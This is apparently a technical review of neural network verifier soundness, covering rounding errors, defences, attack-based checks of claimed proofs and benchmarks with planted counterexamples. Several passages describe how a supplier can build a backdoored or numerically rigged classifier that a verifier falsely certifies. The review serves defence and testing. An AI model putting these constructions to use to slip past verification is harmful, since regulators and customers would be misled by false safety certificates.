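Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to achieve computationally. One difficulty is the number of possible orders of addition, since there are three ways to add three numbers pair by pair and more than 34 million ways to add ten. Zombori and colleagues had already warned that parallel addition can lead to exponentially many different executions, and that a verifier's answer must hold for each of them. A single error bound can cover every order, so a verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. Such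 a bound takes little computation, but it is often much larger than the actual error, so the verifier may fail to prove properties that hold.

### Defences and what they cost

Rounding every bound outward, as in the table, protects against the verifier's own rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is one tool that does this. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) state in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that the guarantee concerns real arithmetic, that the sound mode works only on CPUs, and that users can turn it off to save time. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), PyRAT uses GPUs for larger networks, so the mode is unavailable for the networks with the longest sums. The tool's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) mentions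 floating-point soundness without restricting it to CPUs, but the September 2025 version of the PyRAT paper still includes that restriction. A user who wants the guarantee should check which mode produced the answer.

Another option is to run the verifier in 64 bits. α,β-CROWN can use either precision, according to Ladner and colleagues. The change makes each relative rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but it doubles memory use and makes runs much longer on most graphics processors. It greatly reduces accidental errors in the verifier's bounds, though the deployed network still computes in 32 bits. It also does not protect against deliberate deception, since MIPVerify's solvers already used 64 bits when Zombori and colleagues fooled them.

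Zombori and colleagues suggest a simple defence against their switch: changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. The digit classifier's test accuracy stayed at 98.11 percent. The two huge weights no longer cancel exactly, so it no longer matters what happens to the lost 1. In about half of the attempts, the switch then stays off permanently. In one of the other attempts, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3 percent of the test images. An inspector could approve the altered network instead of the original, and the approval would be valid even if the change had disabled the backdoor. But this defence addresses only one construction, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

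Jia and Rinard reject the idea of allowing for rounding errors with a safety margin, such as verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. Their reasons are that nothing guarantees the margin is large enough and that a designer can multiply the network's scores until a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ becomes a difference of 1.

A margin does work if someone calculates how large the rounding error can be. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the network's output can change. Let m be the lead of the predicted class over a rival at the original input. In exact arithmetic the lead can shrink by at most L·ε within distance ε, so the usual check is m > L·ε. Murray's check is

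m − L·ε − E > 0,

where E limits the rounding error at the original input plus the rounding error at any other input in the region. The certifier calculates E layer by layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴ (apart from numbers very close to zero, which the method handles separately). For a sum of n products, the total error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For ω + 1 − ω this gives about 6. The true discrepancy is 1, so the bound is valid but loose.

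Certification becomes harder because the network must pass a stricter test. Murray compared the share of test inputs that the certifier could prove robust with and without the rounding term:

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
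| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

In the last column, error and activation sizes measured with a 64-bit run of the same network replace some of the worst-case assumptions. The drop is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the perturbation, so the rounding errors are large compared with the margin used in the check. Network size doesn't explain the exception, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses little more than one percentage point.

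Murray's method takes a few milliseconds per input, but it covers only fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU, and it could not handle the 16-bit versions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, n·u is 1.5 at that precision, so the error bound exceeds the quantity it is supposed to correct. Even at 32 bits, GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison.

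A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) converts the network to plain C code and passes it to general software verifiers, which can model floating-point behaviour exactly. It concludes that this is feasible in principle but that existing tools can't yet handle the scale.

Developers can also constrain the deployment, for example by using libraries that always add numbers in the same order. According to *TAO*, such systems are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work. The proof then applies only to that environment, and updating the library or changing the processor may invalidate it. VNN-COMP holds the software constant for its reference runs. Ladner and colleagues say this makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

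Jia and Rinard propose restricting the network's weights and activations to multiples of a fixed unit, coarse enough that the resulting steps in the output are more than twice the largest possible rounding error. The program can then round to the nearest step and recover the exact result, so all implementations agree with one another and with the verifier. Developers have to train a different network for this purpose, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard considered such training much less studied than ordinary training.

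### How often rounding matters on ordinary networks

Most of these failures involve networks built to deceive a verifier, and even Jia and Rinard had to choose their images very carefully. A team that trained its own network may reasonably doubt that rounding will ever change a verdict.

Murray's experiments largely support that view. Murray ran a PGD attack on every certified test image for the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, roughly 22,000 images, and found no other image within the standard distance that the 32-bit network classified differently. Counterexamples turned up only when Murray searched near the decision boundary with distances of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far smaller than the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Most images probably passed the check by a wide margin, and the rounding errors were probably tiny.

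Jia and Rinard's results allow a rough estimate of how often rounding errors could invalidate the certificates of a complete verifier, which leaves less margin for such errors. Their random search always succeeded when the correct class's smallest lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. If these leads were spread evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than one certified image in a million would fall in that range. The search once succeeded with a lead of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the real share could be higher, but it would probably still be far below one percent.

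Some ordinary uses are riskier than this suggests. People often look for the largest ε for which a network is robust by raising ε until the verifier no longer succeeds. This leads them to the boundary, much as Jia and Rinard's darkening did. Developers face similar difficulties when they use networks designed to have very small margins as tests. Lower precision also increases the risk. When Murray ran the same networks in 16 bits, the distances at which counterexamples appeared rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, which is still below the standard distances but no longer negligible. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong answers on large benchmarks, but don't say how often.

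The case is different when the network comes from someone else. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The exact-arithmetic certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but PGD found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes gave 204 wrong certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 percent of the certified CIFAR-10 images. The check with the rounding term rejected all of these images, but it also certified no others on the altered networks.

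A regulator or customer who receives a finished network therefore can't assume that its rounding errors are small, because the supplier controls their size. Running the attack on the deployed system is a sensible minimum, and it would have caught the added million. It would probably have missed the nine-pixel trigger, so a recipient who needs a guarantee also needs a verifier whose proof accounts for the deployed network's rounding.

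## Attacking every claimed proof during development

A verifier's developers can attack its proofs long before a regulator or customer does. They have thousands of instances to try, and when an attack succeeds they can open the code and fix it. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Run the verifier with its own attack switched off.
2. Collect every "unsat" answer, along with the version and settings that produced it.
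3. Attack each of these instances with an independent program.
4. If the attack finds a counterexample, run the network on it in a separate runtime.
5. Check the input and output against the original property file.
6. Shrink the failing instance.
7. Repair the bug.
8. Keep the instance as a regression test, to run again after every change to the code.

### Switching off the built-in attack

A verifier that attacks first answers "sat" on every instance with an easy counterexample, so those instances never test its bounds. Turning the attack off makes them very useful tests, because the correct answer is already known. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN alone found counterexamples for 1,182 of the 3,373 instances. If a verifier answers "unsat" on any of these, the existing counterexample shows that it has a bug, except in borderline cases that depend on rounding.

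Turning off one setting may not disable every search for counterexamples. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) explains that branch and bound also uses these searches, which supply upper limits on the minimum it is trying to bound. Agate ran its attack and its interval bound calculation in parallel, so a faulty bound might show up only if the calculation finished before the attack. Developers have to disable all such searches or make the tool record its bounds and continue after it finds a counterexample.

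### Why the attack needs its own code

An attack that shares code with the verifier can make the same mistake and miss the counterexample. In the three-input pooling example, the true sum at (1, 1, 1) is 2, which breaks the limit of 1.8, but the faulty code counts the middle input only once. If the attack evaluated the network with that code, it would still move to (1, 1, 1), because raising any input still raises the sum, but it would calculate 1.5 there and report no violation.

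A parser shared by the verifier and the attack causes the same problem. If the parser joins two conditions with "and" where the file has "or", the verifier proves too weak a property, and the attack searches for a counterexample to that weaker property. Agate has this risk because it first merges the network and the property into a single model, so any error in the merging would affect both its attack and its bounds.

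The verifier and the attack should share only the network file and the property file. If both use the same parser, even the official one for VNN-LIB 2.0, a bug in it could make both misread the property. Every regular-track benchmark in 2026 came in both versions of VNN-LIB, so a developer can have the verifier read one version and the attack read the other.

### Random points and gradient steps

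The simplest attack runs the network on random points in the region. On the toy network with the constant 1.5, about one random point in seven is a counterexample, so the attack succeeds almost immediately. On the pooling example, only one point in 1,500 is a counterexample. The odds get much worse with more inputs. If a network outputs the average of ten inputs between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output stays below 0.9, the chance that a random point violates it is about one in 3.7 billion.

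PGD finds both of these rare violations in one step. In the pooling example, the sum is x₁/2 + x₂ + x₃/2, so all three slopes are positive at the starting point (0, 0, 0). A signed step of size 1 adds 1 to every input and reaches (1, 1, 1). With a step of 0.25, the attack needs four steps. PGD finds the violation in the ten-input average just as easily, for the same reason.

Restarts matter on the toy network, where a quarter of the square is flat. Five independent random starts all land in that quarter about once in a thousand tries. Extra steps wouldn't help a run that is stuck there or caught in a loop, so a developer with a fixed amount of time should use it on new starting points.

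Some choices of loss, the number the attack tries to change, can stop PGD from moving at all. Many implementations use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which converts class scores into probabilities. If the correct class leads by 110 points, the other classes have probabilities of around 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds these probabilities to zero, the gradient becomes zero and PGD doesn't move. Using the difference between two class scores as the loss avoids this problem. With ten classes, the attack can run nine separate searches, each against one wrong class.

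### How much searching is enough

Even an attack with five million steps can miss a counterexample that someone has deliberately hidden. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to withstand PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, or 22,500 steps per search, and planted ten counterexamples in each. They then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million steps in total, and with AutoAttack, a package that combines several attack methods. These stronger attacks found counterexamples in 54 of the 260 regions and none in the other 206.

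Other verifiers can also serve as attackers, since branch and bound searches differently from PGD. On two of these networks, which use sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN found an average of 65 percent of the surviving counterexamples when it split the input region and none when it split on the units. The average is rough because one network had only one surviving counterexample, but the result is still a reason to run more than one kind of search.

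Black-box attacks use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its gradients. SobolBox is unreliable as a prover but can be a good attacker. It refines its most promising samples with a particle swarm (a group of points that move towards the best values found so far) and a local optimiser. SuperSimple finds all its counterexamples with PGD, so the results that Ladner and colleagues report allow a rough comparison:

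| Benchmark | Network inputs | Most counterexamples found by any tool | SuperSimple (PGD) | SobolBox (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Cersyve, control systems | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| CORA, image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 127 | 126 | did not enter |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | did not enter |

PGD did almost as well as the best tool on the image networks but missed nine of the 47 violations on ACAS Xu, where SobolBox missed five. Three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu instance, so the true number of violations is very probably 47. A sensible default is PGD for image networks and both PGD and SobolBox for networks with few inputs. SobolBox also found all 17 known counterexamples on an aircraft-maintenance benchmark with 400 to 800 inputs, and its sampling method supports up to 21,201 inputs.

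The time needed depends mainly on the number of proofs. Attacking each of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 "unsat" answers for one minute would take 33 hours on one machine, which is practical before a release but too slow after every small change. König and colleagues used Amazon's prices to equate the cost of one second on a GPU with that of 46.9 seconds on the single CPU core they gave each CPU tool. At that rate, a black-box search on one CPU core can run about 47 times as long as a PGD attack on a GPU for the same money.

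### Turning other properties into attack targets

Off-the-shelf attacks are usually written to make a classifier change its label, but many properties concern something else, such as whether a controller's output stays within limits. DNNF, a tool by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), converts such properties into problems that these attacks can handle. König and colleagues note that most verification tasks can be translated into robustness questions of this kind.

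The conversion adds a few units to the end of the network. Suppose a violation means that Y0 is at least 2 and Y1 is at most 1. The added units compute

s = ReLU(2 − Y0) + ReLU(Y1 − 1).

Each term is zero when its condition holds and otherwise measures how far the output is from meeting it. For example, an output of Y0 = 1.5 and Y1 = 1.2 gives s = 0.7. The attack lowers s, and any input that brings it to zero is a counterexample. If the file joins two conditions with "or", meeting either one is enough, so the tool can attack them as separate problems. DNNF does this, while Agate combines all the subproblems in one model.

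Converting the property adds code that could itself be wrong. A sign error in the added units would send the attack in the wrong direction, and the developer would see only that the attack found no counterexample. Before relying on a converted property, a developer should test it on an instance with a known counterexample and check that s is zero at that counterexample.

### Replaying a hit

When an attack reports a counterexample, the error may be in the attack rather than the verifier. The attack code may have parsed the property incorrectly, returned an input slightly outside the region or converted the network incorrectly. To check, the developer saves the input, runs it through the original ONNX file in a separate runtime and compares the result with the original property file.

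The saved input has to be in the file's units. Attacks on images often work with rescaled pixels, and converting these back can push a value just beyond its limit. A natural choice of runtime is ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, which VNN-COMP used for its reference runs in 2026. If the violation appears in the attack's framework but not in this runtime, the cause may be rounding, a conversion error or a fault in one of the runtimes. A violation of 10⁻⁷ suggests rounding, while one of 0.2 suggests a bug.

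Some tools do part of this automatically. DNNV, the common interface through which König and colleagues ran their CPU verifiers, runs the network on each counterexample before returning it. According to alabsystems, ny, an experimental verifier written in Rust, does the same. This check prevents false "sat" answers but does not catch false proofs.

The replay should use the counterexample as it appears in the tool's final output. Agate's submission contained a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples after the search, so the tool returned invalid ones. Its developer has since fixed the bug and extended the test suite to catch similar errors.

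### Comparing each layer with its claimed range

An attack on the output reveals a bug only if the property is false. If the limit in the pooling example were 2.5, the property would be true, because the sum never exceeds 2. The faulty code would still compute a maximum of 1.5, but no attack could find a counterexample, so the bug would still be in the code when it was used on the next network.

Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui address this in *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026). Their check compares the verifier's bounds with real runs of the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition that Sui co-develops, includes this check. It works as follows:

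1. Choose an input from the region and run the network on it.
2. Record the value of every unit in every layer.
3. Compare each value with the range that the verifier claims for that unit.
4. If a value lies outside its range, report the unit and the layer.

In the pooling example, the faulty code counts x₂ only in the first window, so it treats the second output as x₃/2 and claims a range of −0.5 to 0.5. The true output is (x₂ + x₃)/2, which is 1 at (1, 1, 1). The check reports the second unit of the pooling layer, where the mistake is.

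A random input is also more likely to expose the error through this check than through an attack on the output. One in four puts the second pooling output outside its claimed range, while one in 1,500 violates the final property. If random inputs reveal no error, the developer can use gradients to push a chosen unit towards the edge of its range.

How precisely the check locates an error depends on what the verifier records. Some tools calculate the ranges of early layers by one method and the final bound by another. If correct interval arithmetic produced the pooling ranges, both outputs would have the valid range −1 to 1, and the first discrepancy would appear at the sum, where the network gives 2 but the verifier's upper bound is 1.5. The developer would know that the two methods disagree but would still have to find the cause.

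In branch and bound, the ranges computed for each case apply only to inputs that belong to that case. If a case assumes that a ReLU is active, an input that makes the ReLU inactive cannot be used to test that case's bounds. A developer can add a second test by keeping a list of all the cases the verifier has closed. When the verifier returns "unsat", every input in the region must belong to at least one of them. In the earlier example of a lost case, the verifier closed only the two left quarters of the square. The counterexample (1, 0.1) lies in neither, which shows that the right half was never closed.

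The layer check cannot detect a misread property, because every range may be right while the final comparison is wrong. It can also miss a range that is slightly too narrow, since the sampled inputs may never produce values in the missing part. ACT had ten results in the 2026 competition that counted as incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues' totals don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, so we can't tell from them whether the check missed any false proofs.

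### Shrinking the failure and repairing the code

Zhou and colleagues point out that DelBugV, Elsaleh and Katz's tool for shrinking failures, needs an instance that triggers the bug before it can start. Attacks can provide one. DelBugV also needs a second verifier as a reference. When the two verifiers disagree, it determines which is wrong by running the network on the input returned with the "sat" answer. If the input violates the property, the verifier that returned "unsat" is wrong. Otherwise the one that returned "sat" is wrong, and the other becomes the reference. That choice is less reliable, because an invalid counterexample from one tool doesn't prove that the other tool's "unsat" is correct.

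Shrinking a network can make a verifier's bug easier to find. The verifier that mixes up interval ends falsely reports "unsat" on the toy network with the constant 1.5, where (1, 0.1) is a counterexample. Both ReLUs are active at that point, so DelBugV's method would replace each one with a copy of its input. The layers then merge into one formula, h = 1.5 − 2x₁, which still equals −0.5 at the counterexample. The faulty verifier computes a lower end of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and again reports "unsat". With no ReLUs and only one weight left, the developer can calculate the correct lower end by hand and see that the sign is the problem.

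If the fault is in a layer's bounding rule, other tools can help test the repair. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* describes a checker that returns a set of values when it can't prove a rule sound. A developer can turn these values into a concrete network on which the rule fails, at least for rules that don't call an external solver or trace bounds back through earlier layers. That network serves as a failing test, found without any attack. In *ConstraintFlow*'s experiments on rules for composite operations, finding a planted bug always took less time than proving the correct version, because one counterexample is enough to reject a rule.

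*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) goes further and generates the rules automatically. When a solver finds counterexamples to a candidate rule, the system uses them to calculate how far the rule is from being sound, and a repair agent handles candidates that fail its checks. This measure can show whether a change has brought the rule closer to being sound, which a pass-or-fail result can't. In the pooling example, the second output exceeds its claimed range by 0.5, and a partial repair might reduce that to 0.1. The rule is sound only if the excess is zero on every possible input, which the solver has to establish separately.

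After the repair, both the original instance and the shrunk one become regression tests. The shrunk one runs quickly and makes the cause easier to find, but the original may depend on interactions that shrinking removed. Both should run with the built-in attack off. Otherwise, the tool may return "sat" and pass without using the repaired code.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Readers of a published result can apply a simple version of the same test without running the verifier. Papers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. They may also report accuracy under attack, the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change the label. For the same network, images and ε,

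certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy can't exceed true robust accuracy, because every certified image is robust. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, because an attack can't succeed on a robust image but may fail on one that isn't robust. If a paper reports 62 percent certified accuracy and 58 percent accuracy under attack, at least 4 percent of the images have false proofs.

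Attacking every claimed proof would have exposed the first backdoored network that Zombori and colleagues built, because MIPVerify's results amounted to a certified accuracy of 95.62 percent while accuracy under PGD was below 70 percent. With the nine-pixel trigger, accuracy under attack was about 97 percent, which would be consistent with a certified accuracy of 95.62 percent.

Comparing totals can also miss false proofs that an attack has already found. Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 images, and a verifier certifies 55, including 10 of the broken ones. Certified accuracy is 55 percent, which is below the 60 percent accuracy under attack, so the totals look consistent even though 10 proofs are false. Authors can expose such errors by publishing the results for each image, or by attacking every certified image, as Murray did.

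König and colleagues compared eight verifiers on 79 networks, using about one GPU year and 16 CPU years of computing, but their scoring did not include this check. The four measures were running time, the number of solved instances and two estimates of how much each verifier adds to the others. Any "sat" or "unsat" answer counted as solved, so a false proof would have improved a verifier's result. One of the measures gives credit specifically for instances that no other verifier solved, so no other verifier can confirm those answers.

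DNNV protected the CPU results against invalid counterexamples by replaying them, but this helped much more on some data sets than on others. On the MNIST networks with ReLU units, 1,744 of the 1,913 instances that the CPU verifiers solved (91 percent) were "unsat" and so had no counterexample to replay. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, only 26 of the 972 solved instances were "unsat".

The published totals allow a rough consistency check. For the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU units, the GPU verifiers together reported 2,180 proofs, and the CPU verifiers together found 169 counterexamples. These add up to 2,349, so they could all be correct. A sum above 2,500 would have meant that at least one instance had both a proof and a counterexample. Some instances might still have both, and only comparing the results instance by instance could rule that out.

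### Dry runs and an AI-written verifier

Before the 2026 competition, its organisers published the software that runs the tools. Teams can install it on their own servers and run the same benchmarks in a Docker container, a self-contained software environment. Ladner and colleagues say they did this partly because running every submission on Amazon machines had become expensive.

Unlike tests of individual layers, a local run tests the installation scripts, file reading and output format together. It would probably have revealed Agate's invalid counterexamples if the developer had run the final version and replayed the results. The time limits for the regular track add up to 132 hours, so a tool that timed out on every instance would need five and a half days on one machine. Most tools need less, and a sample from each benchmark would be enough to find an error that affects every file of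 one type. But a local server may have different processors from the competition machines, so timeouts and borderline rounding cases can still differ.

These checks are particularly relevant to vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote most of the code under their direction. It combines bound propagation, two more detailed ways of representing sets of values, an external optimisation solver and a branch-and-bound procedure for GPUs, so it has most of the components in which other verifiers have had soundness bugs.

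Bak described the development in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying Neural Networks with Vibe Coding*. Vibecheck's entry in the competition report lists its methods but no soundness tests, so the report's main evidence of soundness is the competition results. Vibecheck gave 1,947 "unsat" answers in the regular track, and the organisers counted none of its results as incorrect. Twelve other tools could have refuted those proofs, several of them with strong attacks. This is good evidence against a common, crude bug, such as a misread property format, but weaker evidence about the hardest proofs.

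AI-written code also makes independence harder to judge. If a developer asks the same model to write the verifier, the attack and the tests, all three might contain the same mistake about how a layer works, much as n2v could repeat a mistake from NNV. Using an established attack package and ONNX Runtime avoids much of this risk because other people wrote them for other purposes.

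## Test networks whose correct answer is known

A proof is hardest to check when no attack refutes it and no other tool reproduces it. Troxell and colleagues note that VNN-COMP treats the instance as robust in such cases, which assumes that the verifier is sound.

Test designers can avoid this problem by choosing the correct answer first and building the network to fit it. If a verifier returns the opposite answer, it is wrong, even if no attack or other tool could have exposed the error.

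### Training a network around a hidden counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench from small two-class networks that misclassify a few chosen points and are trained to classify the points around them correctly. For each network they drew 20 random inputs, gave each a random label and placed a box around it that extends ε in each coordinate, with ε set to 0.2 or 0.5. The boxes don't overlap. In ten of the boxes they picked a random point near a corner to become the counterexample, with every coordinate at least 98 percent of ε from the centre. The other ten boxes, the regular instances, have no planted counterexample.

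The training minimises the sum of two losses. One makes the network misclassify the planted points. For a planted point p with correct class y and wrong class t, it is

max(0, f_y(p) − f_t(p) + 0.01),

where f_y and f_t are the network's scores for the two classes. If the correct class leads by 0.3, the loss is 0.31. It falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, and a larger lead brings no further gain. The usual cross-entropy loss has no such cap and keeps increasing the lead, which makes the point easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on four kinds of convolutional network, with five training runs each. With the cap, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden, depending on the network. Without it, the average was at most 1.2.

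The other loss removes every counterexample that an attack can find. In each round of training, PGD attacks all 20 boxes, and the network then learns the correct label for the points PGD reached. Training only on the newest points often makes the network misclassify older ones again, because it is also being trained to misclassify the planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the points from the last 300 rounds for each box and train on all of them. When they kept points from only the last round or the last ten rounds, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. With 100 rounds, the average number that stayed hidden ranged from 3.6 to 8 out of ten.

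After 5,000 rounds, they filtered the results with the attacks described earlier, using five million PGD steps per box plus AutoAttack. Of the 260 planted instances, 206 remained, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. The attacks also found no counterexamples in the 260 regular boxes. A failed attack doesn't prove a box robust, so the benchmark includes no correct answers for the regular boxes, although verifiers have since proved some of them robust.

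### Why random sampling misses the planted points

Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lie from the nearest correctly classified input. On a pooling network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026, which allows a rough estimate of the odds that a random point is a counterexample.

If the misclassified region is a cube centred on the planted point and extending 0.00026 either way along each axis, its sides are 0.00052 long, compared with 1 for the box. A random point in the box then lands in the cube with probability 0.00052²⁵, or about 10⁻⁸². This estimate also assumes that the average distance holds for every planted point and that the cube lies inside the box.

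The most doubtful assumption is that the region is a cube, because the measured distance only gives its nearest edge and it could extend much further in other directions. But even if the cube were 100 times as wide, the probability of a random point landing in it would be about 10⁻³². For five million random points to hit the cube once on average, its sides would have to be 54 percent as long as those of the box. If the region were instead a sheet 0.00052 thick across the whole box, about one random point in 1,900 would land in it, and the filter would almost certainly have removed the instance.

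PGD doesn't depend on luck in the same way, but the gradients give it little guidance here. Training has corrected the network at the points where earlier attacks ended, and the wrong class needs to lead by only 0.01 at the planted point. PGD's signed steps also tend to end in a corner of the box. A planted point can be up to 0.01 away from the nearest corner in each coordinate, almost 40 times the average distance to the edge of the misclassified region, so an attack could reach that corner and still miss the region.

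### Which verifiers gave false proofs

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, splitting either on the network's units or on the input region, and tested two versions of Marabou. The table gives the number of false proofs:

| Networks | Planted instances | α,β-CROWN (units / inputs) | NeuralSAT (units / inputs) | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
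|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 106 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 31 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With average pooling | 20 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With tanh | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| With sigmoid | 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformers | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | not supported | 19 | not supported |

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on 14 percent of all planted instances. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so on 5 percent when they split on units, all because of the pooling bug in their shared library. On 20 of the 25 networks with surviving counterexamples, no verifier gave a false proof. Zhou and colleagues consider this reasonable because the tools are well developed and sound in most cases.

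A zero in the table is good evidence of soundness only if the verifier can prove some instances on that kind of network, and the regular instances help to judge this. On the fully connected networks with four hidden layers, α,β-CROWN proved 55 percent of the regular instances when it split on units and 75 percent when it split the inputs, but none of the 18 planted ones, so its zeros there are meaningful. On the transformers, neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT proved any regular instances, so their zeros there are almost no evidence of soundness. The same is true of PyRAT on the tanh networks.

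### Deliberate bugs that went unnoticed

To test the benchmark's sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues also put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. As described earlier, both tools could discard more than a third of their new cases in every round of splitting without giving a false proof. In a second experiment, the modified tools reduced ε by a chosen percentage and narrowed every computed range by the same percentage, towards the value at the centre of the box.

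The first false proof appeared when the ranges were narrowed by 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network and the tool. The tools did not falsely prove every planted instance of a network until the ranges were narrowed by 31 to 75 percent. A verifier whose ranges are all 20 percent too narrow would therefore have passed the test on all four networks in the experiment.

This is surprising, because the planted points lie so close to the edge of the box that a cut of 3 percent already leaves them outside the region the tool examines. The rest of the box is probably still too hard to prove in 100 seconds, so the faulty tool runs out of time before it can report anything false. Longer time limits should make the test more sensitive but would require more computing.

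### Logic formulas written as networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, is instead built from logical formulas. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 100 random formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution makes all of them true at once. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses.

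The method goes back to *Reluplex* (2017), which translated such formulas into ReLU networks to prove that verification is NP-hard. In the clause "A or B or not C", let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − c. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the value of a clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its three parts), which here is

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

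If A and B are false and C is true, this is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so the clause is false. The other seven combinations all give 1. For a whole formula, the network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the ReLU terms for all the formula's clauses. It equals 1 if every clause is true and is 0 or less if any clause is false.

A verifier works with continuous inputs, however, and fractional inputs can make y₁ equal 1 even when the formula has no solution. For example, no assignment satisfies all eight clauses that can be written with A, B and C, each either plain or negated. But if a, b and c are all 0.5, the parts of every clause add up to 1.5, all the ReLU terms are zero and y₁ is 1. The network therefore has a second output, y₂, which adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. This expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, with a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5. *Floating-Point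 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses the same expression. A counterexample must satisfy both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which only a satisfying assignment of the formula can do.

The network has one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. The eight-clause formula needs 14 hidden units, and the largest formulas need 700. The weights and the inputs at a solution are all small whole numbers, so rounding can't make the answer uncertain.

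SAT ReLU is also a sensitive test for one of the parsing errors described earlier. Since y₂ is never negative, a parser that reads "y₂ ≤ 0" as "y₂ < 0" removes every counterexample. A verifier with this error could give false proofs on any of the 50 satisfiable instances.

These instances test less of a verifier when it finds solutions quickly. Manino reports in the benchmark's public repository, emanino's *NeuroCodeBench*, that Marabou solved all the satisfiable instances instantly in early trials, so it never needed to attempt a proof. Those runs tested its search for counterexamples rather than its bounds. In the same trials, Marabou timed out on unsatisfiable instances with more than two variables. Unsatisfiable instances can reveal the opposite error, a "sat" answer where no counterexample exists.

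### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues also start from mathematics rather than training. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, contains nine recipes for networks that are robust in a given region but hard to verify. In one of them the units come in pairs, for example

- z₁ = s + 0.1
- z₂ = −s + 0.1

where s is a weighted sum of the inputs that ranges from −1 to 1. The two always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the correct class receives the larger value and every other class scores 0, the correct class always wins. A verifier that bounds the units separately finds a range of −0.9 to 1.1 for each and can't rule out that both ReLUs output zero. The recipe can combine 128 such pairs in one network.

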